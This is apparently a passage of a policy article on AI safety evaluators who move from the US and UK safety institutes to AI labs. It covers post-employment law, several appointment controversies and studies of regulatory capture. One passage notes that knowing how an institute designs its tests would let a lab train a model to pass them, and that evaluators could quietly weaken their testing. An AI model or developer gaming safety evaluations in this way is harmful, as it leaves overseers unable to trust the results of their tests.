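The promise also means that CAISI loses Christiano's help with designing and running evaluations, the work he joined its predecessor to do, and it has few people with his experience. He can still advise on questions that do not affect OpenAI in particular. OpenAI, meanwhile, gets an overseer who has worked on government tests under two administrations.

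Arguably, the public gains too. Christiano's committee has authority over safety practices inside OpenAI, which CAISI does not. If he thinks a model's safeguards are weak, he can tell people who can delay its release, whereas an adviser at CAISI can only send the company a finding. The foundation's press release calls him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, but his usefulness to the public will depend on whether the committee ever overrules the company and whether anyone outside hears about it.

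### What American law allows after government

Section 207 of title 18 of the United States Code does not ban former officials from working for any company. It makes certain contacts with the government a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison for a wilful violation. Its main limits are:

- **Permanent:** a former official may not try to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific matter that she worked on personally and substantially, if it involved particular parties.
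- **Two years:** the same ban covers specific matters that were under her official responsibility during her last year, even if she did not work on them herself.
- **One year:** a former senior official may not contact her old department, or in some cases her old agency within it, to seek official action on any matter.

Suppose a CAISI evaluator tests a lab's unreleased model in March, finds that it can break into a bank's network, and joins that lab in June. She can start work the day after leaving government. The test would probably count as a specific matter involving the lab, so she could never contact CAISI, or any other federal agency, to argue on the lab's behalf that the finding was wrong. But she could write the argument herself and have a colleague send it, because section 207 generally allows help behind the scenes.

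The permanent ban also matters less because a model can be out of date within a year. If the lab submits a successor model in September, the new test might be a separate matter, and the former evaluator could represent the lab. Whether it is separate could depend on how closely the tests are connected. A single agreement covering both models would make it easier to argue that they are one matter.

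The one-year ban would probably not cover her. In 2024 it applied to officials whose base pay was at least $191,944, excluding the supplement for expensive cities. Nobody in NIST's top ordinary pay band reached that threshold, because the band ended just below it even with the supplement. The ban could still apply to a director or to someone in one of the few better-paid scientific posts.

Section 207 also exempts messages that only provide scientific or technical information, if they follow a procedure the agency has approved. The former evaluator could therefore explain to CAISI how her new employer's monitoring software works. The exemption is sensible because she may be the person at the lab who best understands what the testers need. But its limits are hard to enforce, because an explanation of why a test went wrong can easily become an argument for withdrawing the result.

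Her knowledge of rival labs is a bigger problem, and section 207 does little about it. If she has also tested unreleased models from two competitors, she knows which attacks worked on them and roughly how capable they are. Confidentiality duties would forbid her to pass this on, but she could use it without disclosing anything, for example by steering her new team away from a defence she had seen fail elsewhere.

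### How the British rules differ

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require some officials to get permission before accepting an outside job. The rules apply for two years after senior civil servants leave, and usually for one year after others do. More junior officials have to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had recent official dealings with the prospective employer or access to its competitors' commercial secrets. An evaluator who had tested the employer's model would meet the first condition, and one who had tested its competitors' models would meet the second.

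The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba) advised on jobs for former ministers and the most senior former officials until the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on ministers. Departments still decide on applications from almost everyone else, so an evaluator at the UK institute would normally apply to its parent department. The Commission, which also approves the institute's unusual hiring, would review only the most senior leavers.

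The department could make the same evaluator wait several months before joining the lab, forbid her to lobby the government, and keep her away from the lab's dealings with the institute. These conditions go further than American law because what she knows can lose value during the wait. But she would not go to prison for breaking them, and the department has a reason to be lenient, since fewer engineers would apply if they heard that the institute made people wait six months before their next job.

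Acoba's advice to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, on becoming a senior adviser to Anthropic shows how officials weigh inside knowledge. The committee's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had last had access to official information 14 months earlier, so what he knew was less likely to be current. The Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. Acoba still thought it hard to show that everything he knew was obsolete, and it worried that he might seem to offer the company unfair access to government. Bicer (2026) reported in *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* that Sunak took the job on the condition that he did not lobby the government for Anthropic.

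An evaluator's knowledge of an unreleased model might be worth little six months later, once the public can use the model. Her knowledge of how the institute designs its tests would stay useful for longer, and a lab would need it to train a model to pass them. A department should consider which kind of knowledge she has when it sets her waiting period.

### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

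Matt Clifford helped found the UK institute and later wrote the government's plan for using AI to promote growth. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, Britain's public agency for high-risk research, which was paying to use Anthropic's technology, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026). He gave up the chair five days after the announcement.

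The government had known about the overlap for a month. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Clifford was to stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and to keep ARIA's information from helping the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the government whether any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal.

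McDonald did not answer that question, but he set stricter terms for the two months Clifford agreed to stay on while the government looked for a successor. ARIA could make no new partnerships with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford said he had resigned so that his new job would not become a distraction, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

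Most of this dispute was about ARIA, which does not test models. But Clifford's new job matters to the UK institute because he leads Anthropic's dealings with governments in every region except Anthropic's own. In September the institute complained that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. Clifford was presumably one of the people it would have to persuade to get access, and he knew the institute's founders and weaknesses well. He reports to Tino Cuéllar, according to The Stack. Cuéllar publicly defended Christiano's appointment to the US institute in 2024.

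Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued in the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can leave the state in a weaker position to argue for caution later. A recusal at ARIA does not address that risk, and in a comparable American case neither would section 207, unless the former official personally contacted the government about a matter the law covers.

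### Whether the prospect of a job changes how officials work

Officials who hope to join the industry they oversee may go easy on future employers to win their goodwill. An opposing theory is that they may work harder and be tougher, because handling a difficult case well is the best way to show their skill. Researchers have found evidence for both theories in other agencies.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines US Patent and Trademark Office examiners, many of whom later work for firms that apply for patents or represent applicants. After allowing for differences between examiners and between applications, the study found that examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them than to others. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were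 recruiting. The resulting patents also received fewer citations, which suggests that they were worse.

In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private law firms tended to get tougher results than those who did not. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. However, they also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

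The SEC result could appear even if ambition didn't make the lawyers tougher, because good lawyers win more cases and also get more job offers. The patent study is less open to this objection because it looks at how examiners treated particular firms, and talent doesn't explain why an examiner would be more generous to the firm that later hired her.

The two groups also had different future employers. A patent examiner's generosity directly helps the firm she wants to join. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC instead gains from hiring someone its clients fear, and tougher enforcement brings it more clients. An evaluator who wants to work for a lab is in some ways closer to the patent examiner, since the lab makes the product she tests.

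But an evaluator has less to offer a lab than a patent examiner has to offer a future employer. The UK institute and CAISI cannot block a model's release or fine its developer, so a generous result is worth less than a patent. Labs also need people who can break their safeguards. If an evaluator gets past a new model's defences in six hours and privately explains how, the lab's safety team is more likely to offer her a job than to resent her. For safeguard testing, the theory that officials show off their skill to future employers seems more convincing.

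Public reports give her a different incentive, because a lab that is grateful for a precise private warning may still be annoyed by a headline saying that its model is unsafe. An evaluator could test a model very well and still agree to vaguer wording in the published version. She could also stop looking for weaknesses a little early without anyone noticing, because 50 attempts look reasonable unless someone knows that the 51st would have worked. Patent examiners' decisions are public, so economists can compare thousands of them. The institutes have tested far fewer models and rarely name the people on their testing teams, so nobody could easily repeat the patent study on them.

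CAISI has stopped publishing, which makes this worse because the labs a scientist has tested are then among the few employers who know how good she is. She has less incentive to be tough but still has the same reason to please the labs. The EU AI Office is different because its specialists can help build a case that ends in a fine. A lab might want to hire them as a law firm hires former SEC lawyers, but their leniency would also be worth far more to a company.

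An institute could check whether evaluators are lenient towards labs they later join, without banning anyone from leaving. It could keep a confidential record of who worked on each test and where they went next. When an evaluator joined a lab within a year of testing its model, a colleague with no plans to leave could repeat part of the test, making more attempts and reviewing the wording. If the repeat tests consistently produced worse results for the labs, the institute would have good reason to lengthen its waiting periods.
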